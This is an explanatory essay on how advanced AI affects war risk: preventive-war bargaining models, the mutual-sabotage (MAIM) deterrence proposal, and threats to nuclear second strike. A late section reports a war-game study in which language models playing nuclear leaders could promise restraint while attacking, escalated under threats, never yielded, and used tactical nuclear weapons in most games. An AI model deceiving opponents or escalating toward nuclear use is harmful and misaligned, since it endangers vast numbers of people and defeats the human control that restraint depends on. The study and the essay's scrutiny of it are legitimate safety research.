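Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over it, and a war would cost each side 20. A then expects 60 − 20, or 40, from fighting, and B expects 40 − 20, or 20. Any division that gives A between 40 and 80 leaves both better off than a war. In general, if A wins with probability *p*, the territory is worth *V*, and a war would cost A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*, both sides prefer a deal that gives A anything between

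*pV* − *a* and *pV* + *b*.

The range is *a* + *b* wide, so a deal exists whenever war costs anything.

Fearon gave two main reasons why governments might still fight. One is that each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate that strength. If B wrongly thought it had a 90 per cent chance of winning, it would expect 70 from a war while A expected 40, and no division of 100 could satisfy both. AI could make such mistakes more common. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a secret cyberattack may have crippled one side's forces without that side knowing.

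The other reason is the *commitment problem*, the inability of a party to bind itself not to exploit greater strength later. Suppose B is building something that will cut A's chance of winning a war from 60 per cent to 10 per cent. B could offer A a permanent share of 45, which A would prefer to fighting. But once B is strong it can demand a new division that matches its new strength and leaves A with about 10, and no court can hold it to its promise. A therefore compares the 40 it expects from fighting now with the 10 it expects later, plus whatever B can hand over today and never take back. If A's chance of winning is *p*₁ now and *p*₂ later, and *g* is the most that B can hand over, A attacks when

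(*p*₁ − *p*₂)*V* > *a* + *g*.

If *g* is 15, the left side is 50 and the right side is 35, so A fights, although peace would have saved the two states 40 between them. If A's chance were to fall only to 40 per cent, the left side would be 20 and A would accept its decline. Large, sudden shifts in power are therefore more dangerous than slow ones. In 1914 several German generals wanted war soon because they expected rearmament to make Russia too strong by about 1917.

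Now suppose B has nuclear weapons, a nuclear war would cost A 1,000, and *r* is the chance that A's attack would start one. The condition becomes

(*p*₁ − *p*₂)*V* > *a* + *g* + 1,000*r*.

With the first set of numbers, A attacks only if the nuclear risk is below 1.5 per cent. At 5 per cent, the right side is 85, which is above 50, so A stays at peace. Fear of retaliation can thus deter a preventive war that a shift in power would otherwise cause.

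This works because the territory is worth much less than A would lose in a nuclear war. If A's leaders thought their country's independence was at stake, and that losing it would be as bad as nuclear war, *V* would rise to 1,000 and the left side to 500. A would then attack at any nuclear risk below 46.5 per cent, even though its leaders feared nuclear war as much as before.

### What a government would have to believe before it attacked

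A government that attacks an AI project wants to stop something instead of winning territory, so the comparison needs different terms. Let *s* be the chance that the project, if left alone, will end in the rival's dominance or in a loss of control, and let *e* be the chance that an attack would prevent this. *V* is what the attacker would lose in such an outcome, and *c* is the cost of the attack and of any ordinary reprisals. As before, *r* is the chance of a nuclear war, and *N* is the loss from one. Attacking is better than waiting when

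*s* × *e* × *V* > *c* + *r* × *N*.

The next table uses invented numbers, with *V* and *N* both at 1,000 and *c* at 50.

| What officials believe | *s* | *e* | Expected benefit of attacking | Highest nuclear risk worth running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is science fiction | 1% | 50% | 5 | None |
| It is a serious possibility, but sabotage may fail | 30% | 30% | 90 | 4% |
| It is almost here, and an attack would probably work | 80% | 70% | 560 | 51% |

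Officials now probably think more like those in the top row, as Rendall and colleagues expect, and such doubt may be more common in Beijing than in Washington. In a December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney reports that a larger share of influential people in China seem sceptical that today's language models can lead to superintelligence.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that push a state towards preventive war and applies them to AGI. Burdette and Demelash rate the danger much lower than the proposers of MAIM do, but the newsletter Import AI drew a dilemma from their work. If the danger of attack depends on leaders believing in powerful AI, then their disbelief may be keeping the peace, and warning governments about the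 technology could make an attack more likely.

It is also doubtful that an attack would succeed. Nobody knows whether cyberattacks could stop a large project, and missiles would have to hit data centres spread over a continent. Chips may be an easier target. A large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

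The two leading AI powers also have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues, drawing partly on Burdette and Demelash, find it hard to imagine either one starting a war over activity that looks harmless. History supports this view. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but none of the three countries attacked had a nuclear weapon. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 and decided against it, even though China could not have struck back at American cities.

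Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most likely to attack if it could see that a rival's AI systems were rapidly designing better ones, a process called an intelligence explosion. A cautious government might wait for clear evidence of this, but by then its rival's AI might be good enough at defending itself that an attack would fail. A government that took the danger seriously might therefore feel pressure to strike early, on weak evidence.

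The leading country could try to solve the commitment problem by reassuring its rival. Delaney suggests that the United States might write into its AI systems' basic instructions that they must not help to overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build a system without this rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit. China would also need some way to check that the instructions were real. He adds that a country able to dominate its rivals might choose not to, because conquest would still bring some losses and the country could grow rich without it. This is plausible, but a Chinese leader who relied on it would be risking China's independence.

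### The plan for mutual sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments turn this danger into a deterrent. They argued that a state racing for superintelligence threatens its rivals. If it keeps control of the system, it can dominate them, and if it loses control, the disaster may reach them too. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, and a government that knows this has less reason to start it.

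*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It predicts that states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone plans it, and it recommends that governments make these threats clear and orderly. Someone can accept the prediction and still think the recommendation is dangerous.

The plan's main target is an *intelligence recursion*, in which thousands of AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Under the plan, states would threaten a series of increasingly severe responses. A state would first spy on a rival's project, then covertly sabotage it, for example by corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks, then strike data centres or power stations with missiles, and finally threaten things that have nothing to do with AI. This gradual approach gives the rival several chances to stop.

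Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, list the measures they think would keep deterrence stable. States should explain in advance what they would do at each stage, tie their threats to concrete security interests, and keep discussing which projects they consider intolerable. They should avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as an escalation. Eventually they should allow checks on one another, including AI-assisted inspections of data centres. The original proposal also called for building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

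Under MAIM, countries would leave their own data centres open to attack, because a country that felt safe from sabotage might be tempted to build superintelligence. There is a precedent from the Cold War. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to attack.

### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

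| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack that has already begun | A project that a rival thinks could soon bring dominance |
| How visible the trigger is | Nobody could miss exploding warheads | Spies must infer it from chips, power use and research |
| What the response destroys | Cities, industry and armies | An AI project at first, and possibly much more later |
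| What the state gains by carrying out its threat | Very little, since its own country is in ruins | It may remove the danger |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Each country's people | Each country's AI projects |

A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation, at least if the sabotage is a cyberattack. A government that wrecks a dangerous AI project may save itself, whereas a president who has already lost 20 cities gains little by firing back. The threat becomes less believable as the attacks become more severe. Firing missiles at data centres in Texas could start the nuclear war that the attacker also wants to avoid, so a threat to do it is hard to believe for the same reason as the American promise to defend Paris.

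MAIM has two other unusual features. The threatened state doesn't have to survive a first strike to respond, because it acts before the rival finishes its project. It may also act in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage, since the risk of losing a project can deter a government no matter who is responsible. But a victim that doesn't know who attacked it also doesn't know whose demands to meet, and may blame the wrong country.

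### Whether anyone could see the trigger in time

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons why one state might misjudge another's progress in AI. First, spies can count chips and data centres, but much progress comes from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials by releasing R1, a model it had developed far more cheaply than comparable American systems. Second, progress may come too fast for a government to notice and respond. Third, many laboratories are working at once, often on several sites, so there is a lot to watch. Fourth, spying can itself increase tension, because agents who learn how close a rival is may also steal what their own country needs to catch up.

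A government could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress toward superintelligence. If China bought a huge stock of chips for a national cloud-computing service, Washington might mistake the project for a race to superintelligence and sabotage it. Or American spies might miss a new AI design and learn of it only when China had won the race. If each side also fears that the other is about to attack, both have a reason to attack first.

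False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that an intelligence service detects 80 per cent of real cases but wrongly raises the alarm in 10 per cent of the other years. Over a hundred years it would raise about 4 correct alarms and 9 or 10 false ones, so a leader who attacked at every alarm would be wrong about 70 per cent of the time.

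Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes war more likely, but they blame the race for superintelligence, not MAIM. They argue that frightened governments would make the same mistakes without an agreed system of threats, and might make them sooner. They add that in most forecasts an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They are right that MAIM did not create the problem, but under MAIM governments would prepare their sabotage in advance, and a government with a plan ready can act faster on a false alarm.

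Inspections would help with most of Arnold's difficulties, and the proposers hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to allow inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a government would have to decide when to threaten its rival before it had the inspections that could help it decide. He notes that the government could instead threaten something other than the suspected project, but it would then be using blackmail to get information. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states have no strong reason to accept inspections now, and that fear of sabotage could give them one.

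### Whether threats need a clear line

Abecassis sets seven conditions for a successful deterrent. Three concern the line that the rival must not cross: the rival can't do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, others can see it cross, and it knows where the line is. The threatening state must also be able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh the rival's expected gain, and the rival must respond to costs and benefits.

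He thinks the weakest part of MAIM is the line that would trigger a response. If the line is the start of fully automated AI research, the response may come too late. A country could also approach it in steps so small that no single one seems worth a war, as when a company lets AI do a little more of its research each month. An earlier line would be hard to draw without forbidding ordinary software work, because a model that writes excellent software can also help design the next model. Even the developers can't always predict what a model will do, and they may find ways to improve it after training.

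Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how devastating it would have to be, and no enemy has tested the threat by bringing down the American power grid. Small acts of sabotage could also show a rival that it had gone too far before anyone fired a missile.

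Vague threats can deter, but the comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks, because ambiguity works best when people recognise the act they are supposed to avoid. A government that shuts down another country's electricity knows that it has attacked someone, while engineers who improve a coding model may not know that a foreign government considers it a step towards conquest.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at the gathering of huge numbers of chips in one place. Outsiders can observe both. The drawback would be serious, because a ban on large data centres would also hold up medical research and many other harmless uses.

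### Whether sabotage would work, and whether it would deter

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the threat resembles nuclear deterrence closely enough to succeed. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Delaney question whether states could respond reliably and whether the United States or China could gain a decisive lead when only months separate them. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap in 2026 at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, but President Trump said in September that America was at least a year ahead. If the smaller figure is right, China has less reason to attack, since it can expect to catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could quickly turn a small lead into a large one.

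Sabotage may also do less damage than its planners hope. Developers track a model closely during training and can return to a saved copy if someone corrupts it. Abecassis writes that Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In war games he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both continued at a slower pace. He admits the sample is small. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

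Hendrycks and Khoja, however, point out that the largest AI systems need data centres so big and hot that they would be hard to put underground. Most AI laboratories have poor security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A country could fix these weaknesses, but it would lose time doing so. This is a good case that sabotage could delay a project, perhaps by a year or more, but weaker evidence that it could stop one.

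The difference is important because of an objection in Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary. A government that gives up its AI project loses the project, and a government whose rivals destroy it also loses the project. If the two losses are nearly the same, the threat adds little to the cost of trying. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a government, the project costs 10, and sabotage succeeds with probability *m*. Trying is worthwhile when

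100(1 − *m*) > 10.

Sabotage would have to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time to deter this government. If it succeeded only half the time, the government would expect to gain 50 − 10, or 40, by going ahead. Its rivals would then have to threaten additional expected harm of more than 40. Abecassis expects them to make such threats, and warns that MAIM would turn from a plan to make projects fail into a threat of wider war.

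Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to build superintelligence. That government would have to spend money and effort on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose a less dangerous method if its rivals objected most strongly to automated research. If it refused all talks and inspections, other states would at least know what it intended. MAIM would then serve to slow a race and gather information, which is a more modest aim than preventing superintelligence. They still think no state would press on if it expected such a strong response.

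### Escalation

Rehman and colleagues also warn that a state with poor information might attack too early, and they call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the coercion comes from the state seeking dominance, and that its rivals would be acting in self-defence. Governments may come to accept this argument, but if China attacked American data centres, the United States might still retaliate even if the attack was justified.

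Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how the milder responses could stop working. A well-funded project might use thousands of AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in its own software, and better surveillance could keep out spies and saboteurs. Its rivals would then have little left to threaten except missile strikes, which might hit the wrong building if the project had begun to hide its work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that MAIM works only if the main governments already believe in it, because a leader who doesn't think superintelligence is dangerous won't expect anyone to start a war over it.

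Delaney tries to quantify the whole argument, with the United States in the lead and China as the possible attacker. He sees a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he sees a 60 per cent chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If those attacks happen, he sees a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent, his estimate of the chance that MAIM will accurately describe events.

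His figures also imply a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, though he does not say this. A refusal need not lead to war, and the numbers are personal guesses. If they are roughly right, the United States would choose to risk a world war twice for every three times the plan worked.

These outcomes also depend on one another. An American promise to retaliate could prevent the sabotage by making China less likely to attack, but it would also protect an American race for superintelligence. Delaney therefore thinks the right policy depends on what one fears most. Someone who thinks nobody will learn to control superintelligence without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one, while those who think a war over AI is likely to cause a nuclear winter will want to avoid such threats.

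Russia may be more dangerous than China in this respect because it has many nuclear weapons but little chance of building superintelligence first. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in this position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' best models. An agreement between Washington and Beijing to develop superintelligence together, however safely, would not reassure Moscow.

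### How long MAIM could last

Even a successful threat might only delay superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that better chips and algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and the requirement falls by two-thirds each year. After four years it would need about 1,200, which a government could hide in an office building. MAIM would then be harder to enforce, because the project would no longer need a large, hot data centre that rivals could easily find and attack.

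Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the arrangement is temporary. They want it to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until governments can reach a verifiable agreement. The delay would be useful if, for example, researchers learned how to control more powerful systems or governments used the time to negotiate. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the delay could also make AI more dangerous, because governments preparing to sabotage one another would want systems that are good at gaining power over an opponent, and these may be harder to control. They consider this effect uncertain, since governments would train AI to serve their own interests in any case.

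Neither the United States nor China is known to have adopted MAIM. The incident channel they agreed to set up in September 2026 could carry some of the warnings MAIM would need, but it could equally help them avoid such threats. Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, may have helped persuade China that a race for dominance was under way.

RAND researchers have proposed other approaches. Mazarr prefers mutual restraint. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against an enemy's AI-enabled forces. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down. If it worked, a rival's lead would be less frightening, so there would be less reason to attack.

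Protecting data centres conflicts with MAIM, because a resilient American AI industry would be harder to sabotage and China would lose much of its ability to stop an American project without using missiles. Beijing might see the protection as a sign that Washington was about to try for dominance, even if the Americans only wanted to survive an attack. The commitment problem would remain, because the United States could not easily prove that it would never use its protected systems against China. Resilience alone would not reduce the danger of losing control of AI either, since developers could keep building more powerful systems.

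## Whether AI weakens nuclear deterrence

A country that fell far behind in AI might still be safe from conquest if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's wealth, yet they can't make Kim Jong Un give up his weapons. A lead in AI would change this only if it let a country destroy or disable a rival's whole arsenal before the rival could use it.

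Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks AI will weaken nuclear deterrence because he expects superintelligent systems to find a rival's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) are unsure whether he is right, but they think the answer matters more than who wins the AI race. If he is right, the winner could demand tribute from the rest of the world. If he is wrong, a United States that lost the race might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still deter an invasion of its own territory.

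James Fearon argues in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution" that AI is unlikely to undo the effects of nuclear weapons. The chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), which Perry World House published with RAND. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, reached a similar conclusion in *Foreign Affairs* the same year and explained it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. They say an attacker could try to destroy every enemy weapon, cut the enemy's leaders off from their forces, or shoot down whatever the enemy fired back.

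### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

A missile submarine can stay underwater for months. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers have to rely mainly on low-frequency sound, which the sea distorts and passing ships drown out. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another.

AI might help find a missile submarine by combining clues that mean little separately, such as a faint noise, a slight magnetic disturbance from the steel hull and a tiny wake picked up by a radar satellite. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine. Shanahan writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that an AI system that reliably found missile submarines could make a country less confident that it can retaliate.

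But the area to search for submarines covers tens of millions of square miles. Most underwater drones have little endurance and can't send secret messages far. An enemy could sabotage or jam sensors placed near its coast, or mislead them by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay close to home, where their navies can protect them. Fearon mentions a suggestion that, if submarines did become easy to find in the oceans, countries could hide missile submarines in large lakes, such as Superior or Baikal, where enemy ships could not reach them.

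The Cold War record partly supports both sides. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy at times tracked Soviet submarines well, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. It never tracked them well enough to destroy them all at once. A country can therefore fall behind for years without losing its deterrent, although its leaders may not know how far behind they are.

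Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels or under netting and move at night or under cloud. AI is better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so an AI system could learn to recognise them from plenty of pictures.

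Even after an attacker finds a mobile launcher, the launcher can drive away while the attacker's missile is in flight. Suppose the launcher travels at 60 kilometres an hour, and a warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres. After a 30-minute flight, the launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, and the attacker would need about 100 warheads to cover that area. If the missile came from a nearby submarine and arrived in 10 minutes, the attacker would need about 11. An attacker that could watch the launcher continuously and steer its missile would need only one. AI could therefore make a large difference if it helped with tracking and steering, but so could a faster launcher, since doubling its speed would quadruple the area an attacker had to cover.

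The defender has other cheap options, such as hanging netting over long stretches of road or building decoys that look and move like launchers. In a crisis it could also destroy some of the satellites, although its enemy might take this as the start of a nuclear war.

### Stopping the missiles or the order to fire

Missile defence could intercept the weapons that survived a first strike. A defence system has to detect the launch, track missiles moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and hit them in under half an hour. AI could help predict their paths and tell real warheads from decoys. But an enemy can hide what its decoys look like, or alter them during tests so that the AI system learns the wrong signs for identifying them. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

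A modest defence is more threatening when combined with a first strike. In the earlier example, an attack on 400 missiles left 20. If a shield had a 95 per cent chance of stopping each of those, one would get through on average, and there would be a 36 per cent chance that none did. China and Russia therefore have reason to worry about an American shield even if it could never stop a full attack.

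States could also avoid a missile shield. Missiles that change course in flight are harder to intercept, and Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean. Fearon points out that smugglers get large quantities of drugs past border guards, and asks why a government could not smuggle in small nuclear bombs the same way. Hidden bombs would preserve deterrence, but they would not make people in the targeted cities feel safer.

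An attacker might instead use a cyberattack to block the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to affect command systems, and the hardest to assess. The American system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and command posts, and some probably contain flaws that a capable AI could find. But some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground and would survive a direct hit. Governments can also disconnect equipment from outside networks and use printed code tables.

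A cyberattack would probably only delay the victim's use of its nuclear weapons. The attacker would still have to destroy them before the victim restored contact with its forces. It also couldn't test its software on the real system without risking discovery, which might lead the victim to conclude that a nuclear attack was about to begin. Some countries have also prepared for their leaders' deaths. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to allow retaliation if its leaders were killed.

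Fearon adds that if both sides feared hidden software in their own systems, neither could be confident of carrying out a complicated attack. In that case, AI might make war slightly less likely. But if only one side could find and remove such software, it would have a large advantage, at least for a time.

### How many weapons have to survive

Suppose a country has 8 submarines at sea. Its enemy finds each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, and destroys every submarine it finds. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − *p*^8.

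| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 57% |
| 0.95 | 34% |
| 0.99 | 8% |
| 0.999 | 0.8% |

One submarine may be enough to deter an attack, because it can carry as many as 200 warheads. If an attacker could find each submarine 99 per cent of the time, there would still be an 8 per cent chance that at least one survived. That is too high for the government in the earlier brinkmanship example, which could accept at most a 1 in 100 risk of nuclear war. If the defending country also had 100 mobile launchers, each with a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance that at least one submarine or launcher survived would rise to 66 per cent.

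The calculation depends heavily on each submarine's chance of being found being independent of the others'. If all the submarines had the same faulty propeller, an enemy that learned to recognise its sound might find all of them. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the enemy's method finds every submarine and a 5 per cent chance that it finds none. Each submarine still has a 95 per cent chance of being found, but the chance that at least one survives falls from 34 to 5 per cent. Countries that use several kinds of submarine, or also keep missiles on land, are less exposed to such a shared weakness.

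The attacker's equipment might also have a hidden flaw. Suppose its AI system finds each submarine with a probability of 0.99 when it works, but officials admit a one-in-ten chance that decoys have fooled it completely. The chance of at least one survivor is then about 17 per cent instead of 8 per cent. More accurate detection could not bring the figure below 10 per cent, because the decoys might still have fooled the system. The attacker could not rule this out with a full rehearsal, because the submarines belong to the enemy. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an adviser who said that AI had located every Chinese weapon with complete certainty.

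Strategists disagree about how much it would matter if a few nuclear weapons survived a first strike. Many academic specialists think that if even a tenth of Russia's weapons got through, the damage would make victory meaningless. The US government has long favored *damage limitation*, the view that losing two cities is far better than losing 20, so it is worth preparing to destroy enemy weapons even if some would escape. On that view, AI would strengthen American threats long before it made a perfect strike possible. The first view is more convincing when a leader could stay at peace, but damage limitation becomes more tempting to a leader who believes the enemy is about to attack.

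### If AI made a first strike affordable

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that high costs have done more than physical limits to prevent a successful first strike. He expects AI to make military hardware perhaps ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford systems that now seem fanciful, such as a dense network of satellites to watch for submarines and tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

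His argument depends on how much each side must spend to offset the other's spending. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can overwhelm a defence cheaply. If AI reduced the interceptor's cost to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage. A country without advanced AI would keep losing even if it understood what was happening.

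Pimpale's evidence does not quite support so large a fall. He uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend roughly half to 70 per cent of their money on research and administration. If AI did all that work for free, costs would fall by half to two-thirds, and the $10 million interceptor would still cost more than the missile. To reach a tenfold fall, AI would also have to remove about 70 to 80 per cent of the cost of manufacturing and launches. Pimpale argues that many of those costs are really engineering costs, because a satellite part made from a few thousand dollars' worth of components can cost more than $100,000. He may be right, but companies would still have to pay for factories, fuel and metal.

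He also thinks future missiles could be accurate enough to destroy silos with much smaller warheads, killing tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Leaders might then feel less moral horror at a first strike. They would also have less reason to fear a nuclear winter, because smaller explosions away from cities would produce less soot. The attacker would still have to worry about retaliation against its own cities.

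Fearon and Winter-Levy's argument depends on countries having time to respond. An attacker could not cover the oceans with sensors or build thousands of interceptors unnoticed. But a better program for analysing existing satellite images might leave no trace, so a rival could become vulnerable without knowing it. Perry World House observes that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, which should give rivals some time. A sudden jump in AI would still be more dangerous than steady progress, and nobody knows how sudden progress will be.

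### Why a mistaken fear could start a war

A government may fear for its arsenal even when the arsenal is safe. Suppose a country that strikes first would lose 20 cities to weapons it failed to destroy, while a country that is struck first would lose 100. A government can then expect to lose fewer cities by striking first if it thinks the chance that its rival is about to attack is above 20 per cent. If it believes that AI has reduced its losses from striking first to 5 cities, that threshold falls to 5 per cent. Its rival can make the same calculation and becomes more suspicious in turn, even if the AI system doesn't work.

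Fearon expects few leaders to plan a surprise attack in peacetime. He thinks the more likely danger is fear on both sides during a severe crisis. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make governments quick to fire. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* argues more broadly that beliefs about AI progress, as well as the progress itself, affect the risks governments will take in adding AI to their nuclear systems.

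Some of the measures that would protect a deterrent would also make an accidental war more likely. Missile trucks crash more often if they drive faster. A government that fears losing its radio links may let junior officers launch without further orders. Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025) describes the related danger that governments will reduce the number of steps before a counterattack. Goldstein and Salib imagine more countries building automatic systems that would launch unless someone entered a code at regular intervals. If the code were lost or the officer responsible for entering it died, such a system could start a war that nobody had ordered.

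They also imagine a weak state threatening to explode a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter. No shield could stop the explosion, so the threat would be close to Kahn's doomsday machine. But exploding a stockpile in a remote place probably wouldn't cause a nuclear winter, because it wouldn't set cities on fire. A country could threaten the world with radioactive fallout instead. Either threat would bring back existential fear as a deterrent, in place of a second strike that was no longer reliable.

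### Whether an AI adviser would be deterred

Deterrence also assumes that the decision-maker fears the consequences. A president may fear for their family and country, but a language model has no obvious equivalent. In another chapter of the volume Fearon contributed to, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns that AI systems may not be deterred from escalation the way people are.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, describes a test of how language models behave in a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action. These did not have to match, so a model could promise restraint and attack. Actions ranged from surrender through conventional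 fighting to all-out nuclear war, and an accident could make an action more severe than the one the model chose.

Newspapers widely reported that the models used nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. The figure is the share of games, not turns, in which at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons (20 of 21 games). Tactical weapons are meant for military targets and are usually smaller than those aimed at cities. All-out attacks were rare.

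How the models responded to threats may matter more. Nuclear threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply, and conflicts escalated faster when both sides' threats were credible. No model gave in or withdrew, even under severe pressure, although models sometimes reduced the violence. Schelling's brinkmanship depends on one side giving way before an accident happens. If each turn carried a 5 per cent chance of all-out war and neither side gave way, the chance of war would exceed 50 per cent after 14 turns.

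These results show that today's kind of model can reason about nuclear threats without being restrained by them, at least in a game. A model might behave differently if it believed real people would die, and all three models dated from 2025. No people played, so the games also can't show whether people would have been more careful under the same rules. A larger problem is that every game began in a crisis between nuclear powers, so the 95 per cent figure doesn't measure how often such a crisis would arise.

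Earlier war games with older models had prompted the same concern. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) reports that Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs crisis simulations at Stanford's Hoover Institution, had seen a disturbing pattern in those games.

The defence strategist Peter W. Singer (not the philosopher) replied to Payne in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), arguing that such games test a situation no government is likely to create. An enemy might trick an AI system with false data, and there is no record of a two-sided nuclear war to train one on. Above all, political leaders would not give up the most important decision of their lives. Xi Jinping has spent years concentrating military authority in his own hands, and a study of more than 9,000 AI projects that China's armed forces put out to bid found none on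 nuclear decisions.

Singer is persuasive about launch orders, but less so about advice. He says leaders would not blindly follow an AI system against their own judgement. However, a system can influence a decision without being obeyed blindly, for example by judging whether a warning is real or choosing which options a president sees. Singer himself warns that missiles that manoeuvre around radar could cut the time for a decision from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than ten. A president with five minutes would have little chance to question what the system reported.

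Some governments may also have more reason to automate than Singer allows. Payne's paper cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, which suggest that automating nuclear threats may make them more credible because it reduces human control. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. A government that feared an AI-assisted attack on its leaders could therefore decide that automatic retaliation was its best protection, as Soviet planners nearly did.

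### Which governments have promised human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made or endorsed statements supporting human control over nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (last reviewed July 2026). The statements vary in strength.

| Country | What it has said |
|---|---|
| United States | It will keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions (May 2026) |
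| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in its nuclear forces (2026) |
| China | Humans must bear ultimate responsibility, and all relevant weapons must stay under human control (November 2025); it also joined the November 2024 statement with the United States |
| Britain | Human political control of its nuclear weapons will continue at all times (2022) |
| France | It will keep human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out nuclear decisions (2022, noted again in 2026) |
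| India | Decisions about nuclear weapons will remain under human control (February 2026) |
| Pakistan | It supports human control over nuclear use and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |

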